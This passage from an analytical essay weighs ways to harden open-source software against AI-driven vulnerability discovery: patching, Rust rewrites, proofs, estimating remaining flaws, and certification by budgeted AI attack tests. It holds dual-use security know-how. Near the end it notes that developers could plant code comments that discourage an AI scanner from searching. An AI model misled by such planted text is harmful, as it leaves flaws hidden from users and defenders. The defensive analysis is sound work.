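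If counting starts from April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, open models of similar ability would be expected between August and October. The NCSC dates the marked rise in AI-driven attacks to September. The timing fits, but these attacks mostly used familiar weaknesses, so it doesn't show that attackers had begun using open models to find new flaws.

Patchlight's three-year schedule would have been too slow. Even if the government had funded it immediately and spread each year's spending evenly, only about $180 million (13%) of the $1.4 billion for open-source fixes would have been spent before April 7.

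IFP published The Great Refactor in August 2025 with a five-year budget, but its target of finishing before 2030 left less than four and a half years. The plan's timeline is three to five years, so it could have finished in time. An organization that opened in January 2027 would have to translate about 2.8 million lines a month to meet the target, the equivalent of nearly 12 simultaneous migrations at GitHub's pace for three years.

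Glasswing's record suggests that no one could patch most critical code in under a year. Between May 22 and November 2, maintainers patched about three of its reported flaws a day. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the reports they already had, without accepting any new ones. The pace could increase, and some of the reports may be duplicates, but the time needed would have to fall by almost three-quarters to come in under a year.

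Installation takes even longer in hospitals. Brundage cites an average of 491 days for hospital equipment, so at that pace a critical update released in early December 2026 would arrive in April 2028. Meeting a one-year deadline for writing patches therefore wouldn't protect hospitals within a year. Testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that attackers will use AI to discover new vulnerabilities while defenders harden existing software.

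### Which plans are still worth finishing late

A late rewrite can still be valuable. If a library stays in use for another 20 years, a Rust version that arrives two years late protects its users for 18 of them, a loss of 10%. The loss is larger if attackers do most of their damage early. The rewrite is also less valuable if patching has removed most of the old flaws by then, so developers on a late project should check whether each library on their list still needs rewriting.

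Proofs lose the least value with time. A better AI model can't find an input that violates a correct theorem about the code, so a proof finished in 2030 would still hold against attackers in 2035, though it needs updating as the code changes.

Early access to an AI model, by contrast, loses most of its value when a model of the same class goes on general sale. Glasswing's partners had nine weeks before that happened. A patch loses some of its value after attackers find the same flaw, but it still protects everyone who hasn't yet been attacked. The search for flaws also has to continue. Prossimo, ISRG's memory-safety project, advises developers to audit all their existing code with AI before attackers do, then review all new code the same way.

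Brundage's tools for hospitals and utilities might become more useful as the number of patches grows. In April, CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) predicted that a large volume of patches would strain the systems that release and install updates. (CNCF, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, supports open-source software for cloud computing.) Administrators would then need an assistant that helps them install patches safely more often.

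A plan may also run out of money before it is finished. If that happened to the Great Refactor, any libraries already finished and adopted would remain useful, but a half-translated library would help nobody. IFP's non-profit could limit this risk by finishing a few libraries at a time and getting them adopted before starting on more. Patching carries almost no such risk because each fix works on its own.

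### Cost assumptions that have changed since 2025

For decades, programmers warned against rewriting a large program from scratch. Willison (2026) traces the best-known version of this advice to an essay from 2000 and thinks coding agents have changed the trade-off. Toub likewise says that a rewrite the size of GitHub's wasn't affordable before agents. Both are right about the work of writing the code. Agents translated Bun in about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but the first stable release came more than three months later.

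Finding flaws has also become cheaper. According to a June 2026 analysis from the Atlantic Council, a think tank, the cost "has collapsed" within months. Brundage's budget already included money for people to inspect flaws and patches, but a funder starting now should spend a larger share on that work. In Patch the Planet, engineers checked every security issue by hand before a maintainer saw it.

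The price of AI usage was a poor guide to the cost of hardening. niplav started from the price of Gemini 2.0 Flash, an inexpensive Google model, which was $0.15 per million tokens (short pieces of text) read, but noted that a capable enough model would cost more. At ten tokens per line, reading the Great Refactor's 100 million lines once would cost $150. The average system in DARPA's final spent about 800 times as much per line on language models, because it used more expensive ones and went over the code many times.

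*March-April 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a newsletter on AI and formal verification, replied to niplav that the cost of tokens sets a "firm lower bound" on the total. This is correct but has mattered little in practice, since AI companies have donated large amounts of usage and the work still has to wait for human review. The newsletter also compared the $1.9 billion estimate with the roughly $5 billion that a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, cost large companies in 2024. The estimate looks affordable by comparison, but hardening open-source libraries wouldn't have prevented that outage. The outage is also a reason not to rush out untested patches.

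Proofs have become cheaper than the proof-cost essay assumed, at least for small programs, and checking a translation may be getting cheaper too. To compare several implementations of one protocol, engineers normally have to write code that connects each one to a common test. OpenAI reports that its coding agent did this for Patch the Planet and produced results within days instead of weeks or months. IFP wants this kind of testing from its validation engine. Experts still had to examine the differences the tests found.

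The Great Refactor's total cost depends much more on those experts than on the price of AI. If AI cost as much per line as it did for Bun, the total would rise from $0.98 to $1.24. If people also had to review every line at 500 lines a day, it would rise to about $3.27.

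## Estimating how many exploitable flaws remain

The number of flaws fixed in a program is a poor measure of its security because it doesn't show how many remain. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, which would leave attackers very little to find if the browser had 300 to begin with, but would change hardly anything if it had 30,000. Nobody can count undiscovered flaws, but biologists have long estimated the number of fish in a lake without draining it, and similar methods work on software up to a point.

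Any estimate depends heavily on whether it counts all suspected flaws or only those confirmed exploitable. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes an AI scanner that turns past CVEs into rules for finding similar mistakes. In 14 projects, including FreeBSD and OpenSSL, it reported 2,933 suspected flaws. The researchers had tested 2,125 of them, and 644 produced a crash or other visible sign of trouble. They classed only 62 as confirmed exploitable. Some of the others may be exploitable too, since 808 were still untested.

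### Comparing two searches

To use capture-recapture, a biologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back and later makes a second catch. If half the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake.

Suppose one search of a library finds 60 flaws, and a separate search of the same version finds 50, of which 30 are also among the 60. The second search found half of the flaws that the first one did, so it probably found about half of all the flaws:

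60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the searches found 80 different flaws (60 + 50 − 30), so about 20 remain.

This works only if the two searches are independent, and searches with the same AI model aren't. Suppose the library really has 200 flaws. The model has a 50% chance of finding each of 100 of them and can't recognize the other 100. Two runs will find about 50 flaws each, with about 25 in common, and the formula again gives 100. Running the model more times won't find the other 100.

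An experiment on Pillow, a Python image library, shows how large the error can be. The researchers ran the CVE-based scanner ten times on an old version of Pillow, using the same small model, GPT-5 mini. Each run reported 125 to 147 suspected flaws. Together, the runs reported 243 different ones, only 56 of which appeared every time. The researchers then used Chao2, a capture-recapture method for multiple searches that relies on how many findings turned up only once or twice. It estimated a total of about 302, so the ten runs seemed to have found 80% of the flaws.

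But people had since disclosed 21 vulnerabilities in that version of Pillow, and the ten runs had found only four of them, or 19%. The scanner's rules and filters had excluded another 16 before they reached the model. The researchers say that 302 is an estimate of what their scanner could report, not of how many vulnerabilities Pillow has. They also hadn't confirmed the 243 findings.

Switching to another model may not improve the estimate much. One GPT-5 mini run covered 78% of what the more expensive GPT-5.5 reported, almost the same as the 79% overlap between two GPT-5 mini runs. Both models come from OpenAI and examined code selected by the same rules. Changing the whole method makes more difference. The researchers tested five combinations of scanner and model on an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library in which 64 flaws later became public. The best combination found 33 of them,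 and all five together found 43. A fuzzer, a human audit and an AI search would probably give a better estimate than three AI models inside the same scanner.

False alarms cause the opposite error. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) repeated identical AI scans five times. Of the known flaws that the models found, 85% turned up in every scan, compared with only 14% of their additional reports. Some of the additional reports may be real, but mistakes that vary from run to run reduce the share of findings that overlap, which raises the estimate. If 15 of the findings unique to each search in the first example were false alarms, the corrected estimate would be 45 × 35 / 30, or about 53 flaws instead of 100. Testers should therefore confirm findings before comparing them.

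Even an estimate based on confirmed findings can overstate the share of flaws already found. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran several models twice on a benchmark and counted only validated flaws. Depending on the model, between 35% and 83% of the combined findings appeared in both runs. If the two runs found equal numbers, the formula implies that together they had found between 77% and 99% of the total. But that total includes only the flaws that the same model, used in the same way, would eventually find.

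Getting the data is also hard. Capture-recapture requires two teams to search the same version of the code, which is the duplication that Gold Eagle is meant to prevent. Different companies are rarely known to have found the same flaw. In *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, Fort describes an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE reported in January 2026 and Anthropic reported 63 days later, and he believes it was the first that both companies had found. One shared flaw is too few for an estimate, because a second would have halved the result. A coordinator could solve this by collecting both teams' reports, recording the overlap and sending maintainers only one report of each flaw.

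### Planting flaws

Another method is to plant flaws in the code and see what share of them a search finds. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and, by Zhang and colleagues' count, 25 real ones. If the systems were equally good at finding both kinds, those 25 were 86% of the real flaws, so the code contained about 29 real flaws in total.

That would leave only four undiscovered flaws in all 24 projects, which is very hard to believe. The developers of curl, one of the projects, have confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 alone. Some of those may have entered the code after the competition, and the test harnesses probably covered only part of curl, but these two factors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

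The likely reason is that real flaws are harder to find than planted ones. Whoever plants a flaw has to know how to trigger it, while the flaws left in old code are the ones that years of testing have missed. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a 15-year-old bug that few people would think to plant, because it appears only when rare conditions in distant parts of the browser coincide.

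Planting too many flaws can make the estimate too high instead. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) found that language models tend to stop after finding a few. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, found 91% of the flaws in C files with one each, but only 39% in files with nine. A tester who used files with nine would multiply the number of real flaws found by about 2.6, though the right multiplier for code with few flaws might be only 1.1. Newer models may search for longer than this older one.

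Instead of planting flaws, testers can search an old version of the code and count how many of its later-disclosed flaws they find, as in the wolfSSL comparison. These flaws are real, but a model's training data may describe them, and the sample contains only flaws that somebody managed to find. Some of the 21 wolfSSL flaws that all five combinations missed were in files that none of the tools could read. Another was the reuse of a value that must be different for each encrypted message, which no rule about a single line of code would catch.

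### The chance of seeing something new

Fuzzing produces so many results that it allows a different kind of estimate. In *STADS* (2018), the software-testing researcher Marcel Böhme compares a fuzzer to a biologist collecting species. Each run of the program is a specimen, and each distinct behavior, such as a new path through the code, is a species. The Good-Turing estimator then gives the chance of discovering something new:

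chance that the next run shows new behavior ≈ behaviors seen exactly once / number of runs

If a fuzzer has run a program ten million times and seen 200 behaviors exactly once, the chance that the next run shows a new behavior is about 200 / 10,000,000, or one in 50,000. Behaviors seen only once were nearly missed, so if there are many of them, the fuzzer probably missed many others. If it has seen every behavior hundreds of times, it has probably already found the ones it can easily reach.

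Böhme found simpler measures unreliable, including one based on how many inputs the fuzzer needed to find its most recent new path. One lucky find can change such a measure a lot, whereas the Good-Turing estimator uses data from the whole campaign.

In *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme suggests that security assessors could use the estimate as a measure of the remaining risk, and that certifiers could set limits on it. The estimate applies only to an attacker whose fuzzer and resources are no better than the assessor's, so it doesn't cover one who runs a fuzzer for a hundred times as long or has an AI model read the code and design the inputs.

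Most new paths are harmless, such as one that prints a different error message, and a flaw can be on a path the fuzzer has already run. In the C example `readings[i] = value`, where `readings` has room for four numbers, positions 2 and 7 run the same code, but only position 7 corrupts memory. A fuzzer that had tried only position 2 would count the path as seen without having triggered the flaw.

*The unreasonable effectiveness of LLMs for auditing Rust code* (Davidoff, 2026) reports an out-of-bounds write that GPT-5.5 found in `jxl-grid`, part of an image decoder. Davidoff had already fuzzed `jxl-grid`, but the fuzzer missed the flaw because triggering it requires a very large image and a 32-bit system.

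A tester could count distinct crashes instead of paths, but Good-Turing would then put the risk at zero for a well-tested program that never crashed during the test. A more cautious rule is that after *n* independent runs without a failure, the failure rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The outside test of lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib, found no memory errors in the Lean code in 106 million runs, so by this rule the rate was below about one in 35 million. An attacker who tried a billion similar inputs could still hit as many as 28 failures, though they might all come from one flaw.

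### Whether flaws are sparse or dense

Fixing one of a program's six flaws helps far more than fixing one of 6,000, as HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* points out. Security researchers have long disagreed about whether vulnerabilities are scarce or plentiful. Dan Geer thought they were scarce enough for a buyer to corner the world market in them. Bruce Schneier thought they were plentiful but unevenly distributed, so removing the easy ones would still help a lot. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023), which quotes both, concludes that modern software in use always has more vulnerabilities to find.

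Exploitable flaws can be common in code and still run out eventually. Chauvin argues in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that critical flaws remained abundant because there were too few skilled people to examine more than a small part of the world's code. AI makes it possible to search nearly all of it. Chauvin expects this to favor defenders in the long run, after a difficult 2026 and 2027 in which fixes slowly reach users.

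Earlier research suggests that flaws run out slowly. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter) examined seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security. About 62% of the vulnerabilities reported in that period had been there at the start, and reports about this old code became less frequent only gradually. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) found that the flaws developers fixed were getting older on average, partly because the code itself was aging. It also found that introducing fuzzers hadn't significantly shortened the lives of memory-safety flaws.

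Stenberg (2026), in *Approaching zero bugs?*, proposes using the age of newly discovered vulnerabilities as a test. If tools had already found nearly all of curl's old vulnerabilities, new discoveries should mostly be recent mistakes, and their average age should fall. In April, neither the age of curl's vulnerabilities nor the number of bug fixes had started to fall. This is good evidence that the searches hadn't finished. A falling age would be harder to interpret, because it could also mean that researchers had switched from scanning old code to scanning new changes.

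### What repeated searches found

The AI searches of the past year or so provide a more direct test, because several teams went over the same heavily examined programs.

| Software | Date | Search | Confirmed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | February 2026 release | Claude Opus | 22 |
| Firefox | April 2026 release | Claude Mythos Preview | 271 |
| curl | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 1 |
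| curl | June 2026 | Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI | 1 by June 12 |
| curl | November 2026 | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 5 |
| OpenSSL | September 2025 release | AISLE | 3 of the 4 published |
| OpenSSL | January 2026 release | AISLE | 12 of 12 |
| OpenSSL | April 2026 release | AISLE | 5 of 7 |

The first round of AI searches on Firefox led to more than 100 bug reports, including the 22 security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). The later round with Mythos Preview found twelve times as many security flaws. The model was better, but Mozilla had also built its own system for running many searches at once, so the better model explains only part of the increase.

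Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high severity, meaning that they looked potentially exploitable and ordinary browsing could trigger them. It assigns this rating without building an exploit to check. In the same month, it fixed roughly 37 flaws that its staff had found with other AI models and another 37 that they had found by methods such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore hadn't made the other searches redundant, and Mozilla says it hasn't found all the hidden flaws yet.

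Researchers used to escape Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behavior. Mozilla froze the relevant prototypes instead of fixing each escape separately. Its logs later showed that the AI tried this route many times and failed. That is good evidence that the change worked, and it doesn't depend on estimating how many such flaws Firefox once had.

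With curl, by contrast, a single search could have led to an underestimate of the remaining flaws. By May, other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. Mythos then found only one vulnerability. About two weeks later, however, Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, reported twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, already a record. The number had risen to 18 by June 12, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. AISLE, which found six of the 18, says the news about Mythos had prompted a wave of research.

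The newest findings in curl are mostly minor. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that, of OSS Scanner's 45 findings in November, the developers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Users had never run into many of the problems. Serious flaws may therefore be getting scarcer in curl even though the total keeps growing. The developers are also becoming stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so a lower total next year wouldn't necessarily mean the code had improved.

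The drop in OpenSSL's vulnerability count, from twelve in the January release to seven in the April release, did not mean that its flaws were running out. Those two releases account for only 19 of the 68 vulnerabilities that stack.watch's *OpenSSL OpenSSL Popular Crypto Implementation Library* counts for 2026. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5* includes a low-severity memory flaw, published on November 17, that more than a year of AI searches had missed and that affects versions as far back as 1.0.2, from 2015.

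In the Linux kernel, the number of flaws found with AI has depended heavily on how researchers used the models. Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University said in an August talk, reported by WeLiveSecurity, that his team had found about 300 kernel flaws with older GPT models. The number rose to about 600 with a better workflow, and to about 1,000 after the team gave the models information about past vulnerabilities. The team couldn't write reports and fixes fast enough to keep up, so maintainers may not have confirmed all of these. A capture-recapture estimate based on the first 300 would very likely have left out flaws that only the later methods could find.

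### Flaw density in Android

Another way to estimate how many flaws remain is to multiply the amount of code by the usual number of flaws per line. The best-known figures for Rust come from Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), which reports one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines, or 0.2 per million. The historical figure for Android's C and C++ code is about 1,000 per million.

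The Rust figure is based on a single flaw, a buffer overflow in an image library, which Google fixed before any public release. With only one flaw to count, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1 per million lines. That would still be about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++, so Rust clearly prevents most memory-safety flaws.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward Rust. Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) reported more than one vulnerability per thousand lines for "many" C and C++ components, such as those for media, so that figure may not be an average for all of Android. People have also had longer to find flaws in the older C and C++ code. The Rust figure dates from November 2025, before this year's large AI searches.

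The figures are more informative about unsafe Rust. About 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is unsafe. If those lines had flaws at the same rate as C or C++ code, they would contain about 200, but Google knew of one. Vander Stoep suggests the number is low because developers review unsafe code more carefully and keep it in small sections that are easier to reason about.

Google's figure for C and C++ also matches the one flaw per thousand lines implied by IFP's savings estimate for the Great Refactor. But Google's figure includes flaws that people have already fixed, whereas a rewrite can remove only the ones that remain. Of curl's 81 confirmed vulnerabilities this year, 14 were mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented, or one per 12,600 lines across its 176,000 lines of C. Rewriting costs less per flaw than patching only if there is at least one memory-safety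 flaw in every 1,600 to 3,400 lines, so patching looks like the better choice for curl unless far more flaws are still hidden. The density could be very different in a library that nobody has searched.

### What AI finds in Rust code

Based on the same curl figures, a Rust version that faithfully reproduced curl's behavior would still have had the other 67 vulnerabilities, or 83% of this year's total. If 70% of the vulnerabilities had concerned memory safety, as is usually claimed for serious flaws, only about 30% would have remained. Most of curl's recent vulnerabilities aren't serious, so the 83% and 30% aren't directly comparable, but a funder who applied the 70% figure to curl would expect far too much from a rewrite.

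AI audits of Rust code have found many flaws of the kinds one would expect to remain. *rust-in-peace* (Sergei G, 2026) reports 63 findings in Rust projects, each confirmed by making the program misbehave. They include crashes on untrusted input, inputs that make a program extremely slow, and ordinary logic errors. In some cases, safe code truncated a large number and passed the wrong value to unsafe code. Two of the flaws were in Chromium's image processing and six in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. By August 6, maintainers had fixed or otherwise resolved 33. The announcement doesn't give the amount of code searched, so one can't calculate a density of flaws to compare with Android's.

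Davidoff, who leads the Rust Secure Code Working Group, used GPT-5.5 to look only for memory-safety flaws and found dozens of issues in widely used Rust libraries, none of them devastating. Such flaws are easy to confirm with Miri, a tool that runs Rust code step by step and reports any violation of the language's rules. If the model couldn't write a test that made Miri report an error, Davidoff could discard the finding before it reached a maintainer. Miri is slow, and it can't run code that calls C libraries, so it can't check many of the wrappers that a translated library would need.

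Miri would also be very useful for capture-recapture, because two teams could use it to confirm their findings in the same way with little effort. The Rust Foundation was auditing Rust libraries with Mythos at the same time, and Davidoff coordinated with it to avoid auditing the same ones. This spared maintainers duplicate reports and covered more code, but it left no overlap from which to estimate how many flaws both audits had missed.

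Neither audit shows how many flaws to expect in Rust that AI has translated from another language. Android's developers wrote much of their Rust from scratch, whereas Bun's agents kept close to the original Zig and left 27,000 lines of unsafe code. At Android's rate for unsafe Rust, those lines would probably contain no memory-safety flaws, and at the rate for C and C++ they would contain about 27.

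## Deciding when a codebase counts as hardened

A government agency could fund the Great Refactor by releasing money each time the project hardens another important library. IFP suggests such milestones but doesn't define when a library would count as hardened. Its success metrics are the number of completed translations, adoption rates, security impact and the health of the surrounding projects. Only the number of translations has a target, which is 100 million lines.

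Translated lines are easy to count, but a team could reach the target by choosing large, well-tested libraries that attackers rarely target. Faulty translations also count as much as good ones. Adoption is closer to what users need, but it helps only if the new version is safer than the old one. Ubuntu's broken `date` command caused damage because so many machines were running it.

Funders care most about security impact, but IFP doesn't explain how to measure it. The number of reported flaws is an unreliable measure because it falls when people stop looking and rises when a better AI model comes out. A new Rust library with no CVEs may have had no reviewers. Project health matters for later upkeep, but even a project as healthy as curl keeps confirming new vulnerabilities.

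Current funders have the same difficulty. OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists more than 60 critical projects that received security funding, 52 fixed vulnerabilities and six new threat models. This work is useful, but these counts don't measure how hard the projects now are to attack. DFRLab's *O$$ Security* (2024), an Atlantic Council study, warns that funders who define the problem as too little money may count grants as success.

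### An attacker and a budget

Someone with enough money and a good enough AI model can probably find a flaw in almost any large program, so a standard has to specify whom the code should withstand. Brundage thinks about Operation Patchlight in this way. He wants it to price low-end attackers out first, and eventually high-end attackers too. For a single library, a testable standard might read:

> Version 3.2 is hardened at the $20,000 level if an independent tester with the source code and $20,000 of usage of the strongest class of AI model available finds no exploitable flaw in 30 days.

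The tester gets the source code because every attacker has it too. The model has to run without its usual safeguards, or the library might pass only because the model refused to attack it. Thirty days gives people time to check the findings and redirect the search.

Deciding which flaws are "exploitable" also requires a rule, since building a working exploit for every suspected flaw would use up the budget. A cautious rule would count a flaw as exploitable if it lets outside input corrupt memory, run commands or reach forbidden data, unless someone can explain why it is harmless. CISA and the FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025) similarly puts the burden of proof on manufacturers, who should publish their reasons if they think a known flaw can't be exploited in their product.

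The $20,000 is far less than a criminal could make from one ransomware attack, so a determined gang could spend more than that. But attackers also look for the cheapest way in, and a program with hundreds of dependencies is only as secure as the weakest one. A funder could set several levels, such as $1,000 for most libraries, $20,000 for critical ones and $500,000 for a handful like OpenSSL. The $1,000 would pay for a search of all of libcurl at the average price in DARPA's final.

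How much a clean result is worth depends on how good the test is at finding flaws. Suppose there is an even chance that a library still has an exploitable flaw, and that the test would find such a flaw 70% of the time. After a clean result, the chance that one remains is

0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 23%

If the test would find the flaw only 20% of the time, the chance is still 44%. A tester should therefore run the same search on an old version of the library with known flaws, and publish the share of those flaws it found alongside the result.

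### Expiry and retesting

A stronger model can find flaws that the model used for testing missed, as Claude Mythos Preview did in Firefox soon after a search with Claude Opus. A clean result can therefore be out of date within months.

The old result doesn't become worthless overnight. It remains relevant to attackers who use open-weight models, since these trail the best ones. But AI usage also gets cheaper, so the same $20,000 buys a more thorough search each year. A certificate could therefore lapse at whichever of these comes first:

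- a new model beats the tested one by an agreed margin on a set of cybersecurity benchmarks
- six months pass
- the maintainers release a version with substantial changes

When a new version of the library is released, the tester could concentrate on the changed lines, as the systems in DARPA's delta scans did. A new AI model would require searching the whole library again. Testers could put less effort into any proved parts and more into the assumptions behind the proofs and the code around those parts.

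OpenSSF's Baseline, a set of security requirements, is a small precedent for expiry. A project that claims to meet the Baseline should name the version it used. OpenSSF accepts only the current version for new claims, and it released new versions in February and August 2026.

Retesting creates a secrecy problem, however. If a certifier withdrew one library's certificate the day after a retest, attackers would know that the library had a serious unpatched flaw. PHP's experience in October shows that even this much information can be dangerous. It would be safer if every certificate tied to an old model lapsed on the same day and the certifier published all the renewals together about 90 days later. By then most maintainers would have had time to fix what the testers found. "Lapsed" would have to mean untested, or each new model would cause a panic about thousands of libraries at once.

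If testers got a model several weeks before its general release, they could retest the most critical libraries before most attackers could use the model.

### What else a standard could require

An attack test can miss things, so a funder should ask for other evidence too. The thresholds here are only suggestions:

| Evidence | Possible requirement | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code in a memory-safe language | 95%, including dependencies | Logic errors |
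| Amount of unsafe code | A written reason and a test for each unsafe block | Safe code that passes a wrong value to unsafe code |
| Proofs | A public list of what is proved and what is assumed | Anything the specification omits |
| Independent attack tests | A clean result at a stated budget | Flaws that only a stronger model would find |
| Time to fix | A patch for serious flaws within 30 days | Flaws that nobody has reported |
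| Installed share | Figures for each main group of users | Whether the new version is actually safer |

Measuring how much of a codebase is written in memory-unsafe languages is straightforward. A 2024 study published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies found that 55% of the code in 172 critical open-source projects was in such languages. The measurement has to include dependencies, since a library written entirely in safe Rust may rely on an old C library for its most difficult operations.

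The trust pages that Tegmark presented in April are a good model for proofs. A tool called VeriLib finds every gap and unproved axiom in a verified project and lists each with a reason. The Lean version of zlib has a trust page. A non-expert funder could at least see how many assumptions there are and hire someone to examine the important ones.

### What existing schemes measure

OpenSSF's *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2026) has 64 requirements at three levels. Most concern how a project is run, such as whether developers log in with a second factor, run automated tests, and offer a private way to report flaws. None concerns the programming language, the amount of unsafe code, the installed share, or attack tests with a budget. At the top level, every change needs approval from someone other than its author, so a library with a single maintainer can't qualify, however good its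 code is.

According to the security company Socket, projects can certify themselves, and the result reflects only their state on that day. They can also qualify quickly. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members* (2026) reports that dozens of projects reached the Baseline through a community event, which CNCF's *Slam26 Spring Transparency Report* (2026) says lasted a month. The work was worthwhile because stolen maintainer accounts are a real danger, but a C library could meet every Baseline requirement and still have all its undiscovered memory-safety flaws.

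OpenSSF's Scorecard automatically rates a project's security practices from zero to ten. It can detect that a project uses fuzzing, for example, but not whether the fuzzing is any good. DFRLab used Scorecard to study popular Python and JavaScript packages and found that funded projects scored moderately better. The data came from a single point in time, so the funding may have improved the projects or gone to ones that were already well run. Scorecard's developers say it isn't meant to be a definitive requirement for all projects. A later release added a separate probe for memory-unsafe practices, which gives funders a little more evidence.

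The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the only one of these schemes with legal force. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws in their products since September 11, 2026. Most of their other duties begin on December 11, 2027, including the requirement to sell products without *known* exploitable flaws. That requirement should push them to install patches, but a library that nobody has searched for flaws would pass because it has no known ones. The act mostly exempts volunteers, so the duty to check a free library falls on the companies that build it into their products.

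In the US, CISA and the FBI asked manufacturers to publish a roadmap by the end of 2025 for removing memory-safety flaws from their most sensitive code, such as code that faces the network. The guidance is voluntary and exempts products whose support ends before 2030. CISA doesn't appear to have published how many companies met the deadline. Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, reports that the agency was still asking for roadmaps in August and that too many companies had moved too slowly. A roadmap is only a plan, so it can't show that any code has changed.

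Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, the officials who led this work, resigned in April 2025, after about 300 companies had signed a related pledge (Nextgov/FCW, *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign*, 2025). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November that they had started their own organization to continue the work (*CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*).

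The US government has also moved away from a common standard. In January 2026 it dropped a rule that made federal agencies collect statements from suppliers about how they develop software. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes the government's complaint that the old process "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments." That objection is reasonable for paperwork but much less so for an attack test, which an agency could still require in its own contracts.

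### A hardened library on 30% of installations

Suppose a team rewrites a C image library in Rust. The new version has almost no unsafe code, matches the old one on millions of images and passes the $20,000 attack test. A year later it runs on 30% of installations, divided like this:

| Where the library runs | Share of all installations | Share of these on the Rust version | Still on C, as a share of all installations |
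|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and browsers | 35% | 80% | 7% |
| Company computers and servers | 25% | 8% | 23% |
| Hospital, factory and household devices | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **30%** | **70%** |

Even if the Rust version is perfect, every flaw in the C version still threatens 70% of installations. The rewrite may even make those installations easier to attack, because a careful team documents each place where the new version deliberately behaves differently. Some of those differences will be fixes for memory errors, and an attacker can use the list to find the same errors in the C version. The team should therefore patch the C version before publishing the list, so a rewrite doesn't end the need for find-and-patch.

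Many of the company computers could stay exposed for a long time. CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organizations in Verizon's latest study fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Attackers are already using those flaws, so a company would probably feel less urgency about replacing a library with no publicly known flaw.

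Hospitals are slower to update, and ARPA-H says health care technology can take over a year to patch at scale. If every device still running the old version is equally likely to be updated on any given day, and the average wait is the 491 days that Brundage cites, 48% of hospital equipment would still run the old version after one year and 23% after two. The delay could be longer, since a manufacturer may want to test a new library more thoroughly than a small patch.

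Industrial operators can patch often and still leave many machines unpatched. In a survey by TXOne, which sells security products for factories, 90% of respondents said they patched often or very often, but only 24% said the updates reached more than 90% of their equipment (TXOne's *From Visibility to Action*). Common obstacles were old systems that can't take the update and equipment the owners had lost track of. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (2025) adds that operators often have to wait for a maintenance window and the vendor's approval.

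Some device owners can't get the fix at all. *AutoFirm* (2024) measured how long flaws in reused libraries had been known when manufacturers released firmware, the software built into devices, containing them. The longest delay was 4,500 days, or about 12 years. Someone who installed every update for such a device would still have had the old library.

So a funder should report both that the library is hardened at the $20,000 level and that 30% of installations run the hardened code. It could also split the team's payment, with perhaps half paid when the code passes and the rest as Linux distributions and device makers adopt it. It would be unfair to hold the team responsible for a hospital's maintenance schedule, so an agency that wants hospitals to run the hardened code should also pay for installation. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recommends that organizations set a target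 time for getting critical patches onto 100% of affected machines and then measure how close they come.

Measuring the installed share accurately takes some work. Browser makers and Linux distributions can estimate it for their own software, and researchers could sample device firmware, as *AutoFirm* did. Download counts would be a poor substitute because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

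### Gaming the metrics

Once money depends on a number, people will look for easy ways to improve it. A team could raise its share of safe Rust by moving the difficult work into a separate C library. A maintainer could shorten the average time to fix by rejecting awkward reports. Auditing a random sample of dependencies and rejected reports would catch much of this without slowing everyone down.

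A flawed library can also pass an attack test if its developers keep retaking it. Suppose the library has a 30% chance of passing each time. If its developers take the test four times without changing the code, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 76%. The certifier should register every test before it starts and publish every result, but withhold the details of unpatched flaws. After a failure, the developers should have to fix the flaw and explain what they changed before trying again.

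A dishonest developer could also add source code comments that discourage the model from searching, such as a claim that the code is already verified. Testers should therefore search at least one copy with the comments removed, much as the outside tester of lean-zip did.

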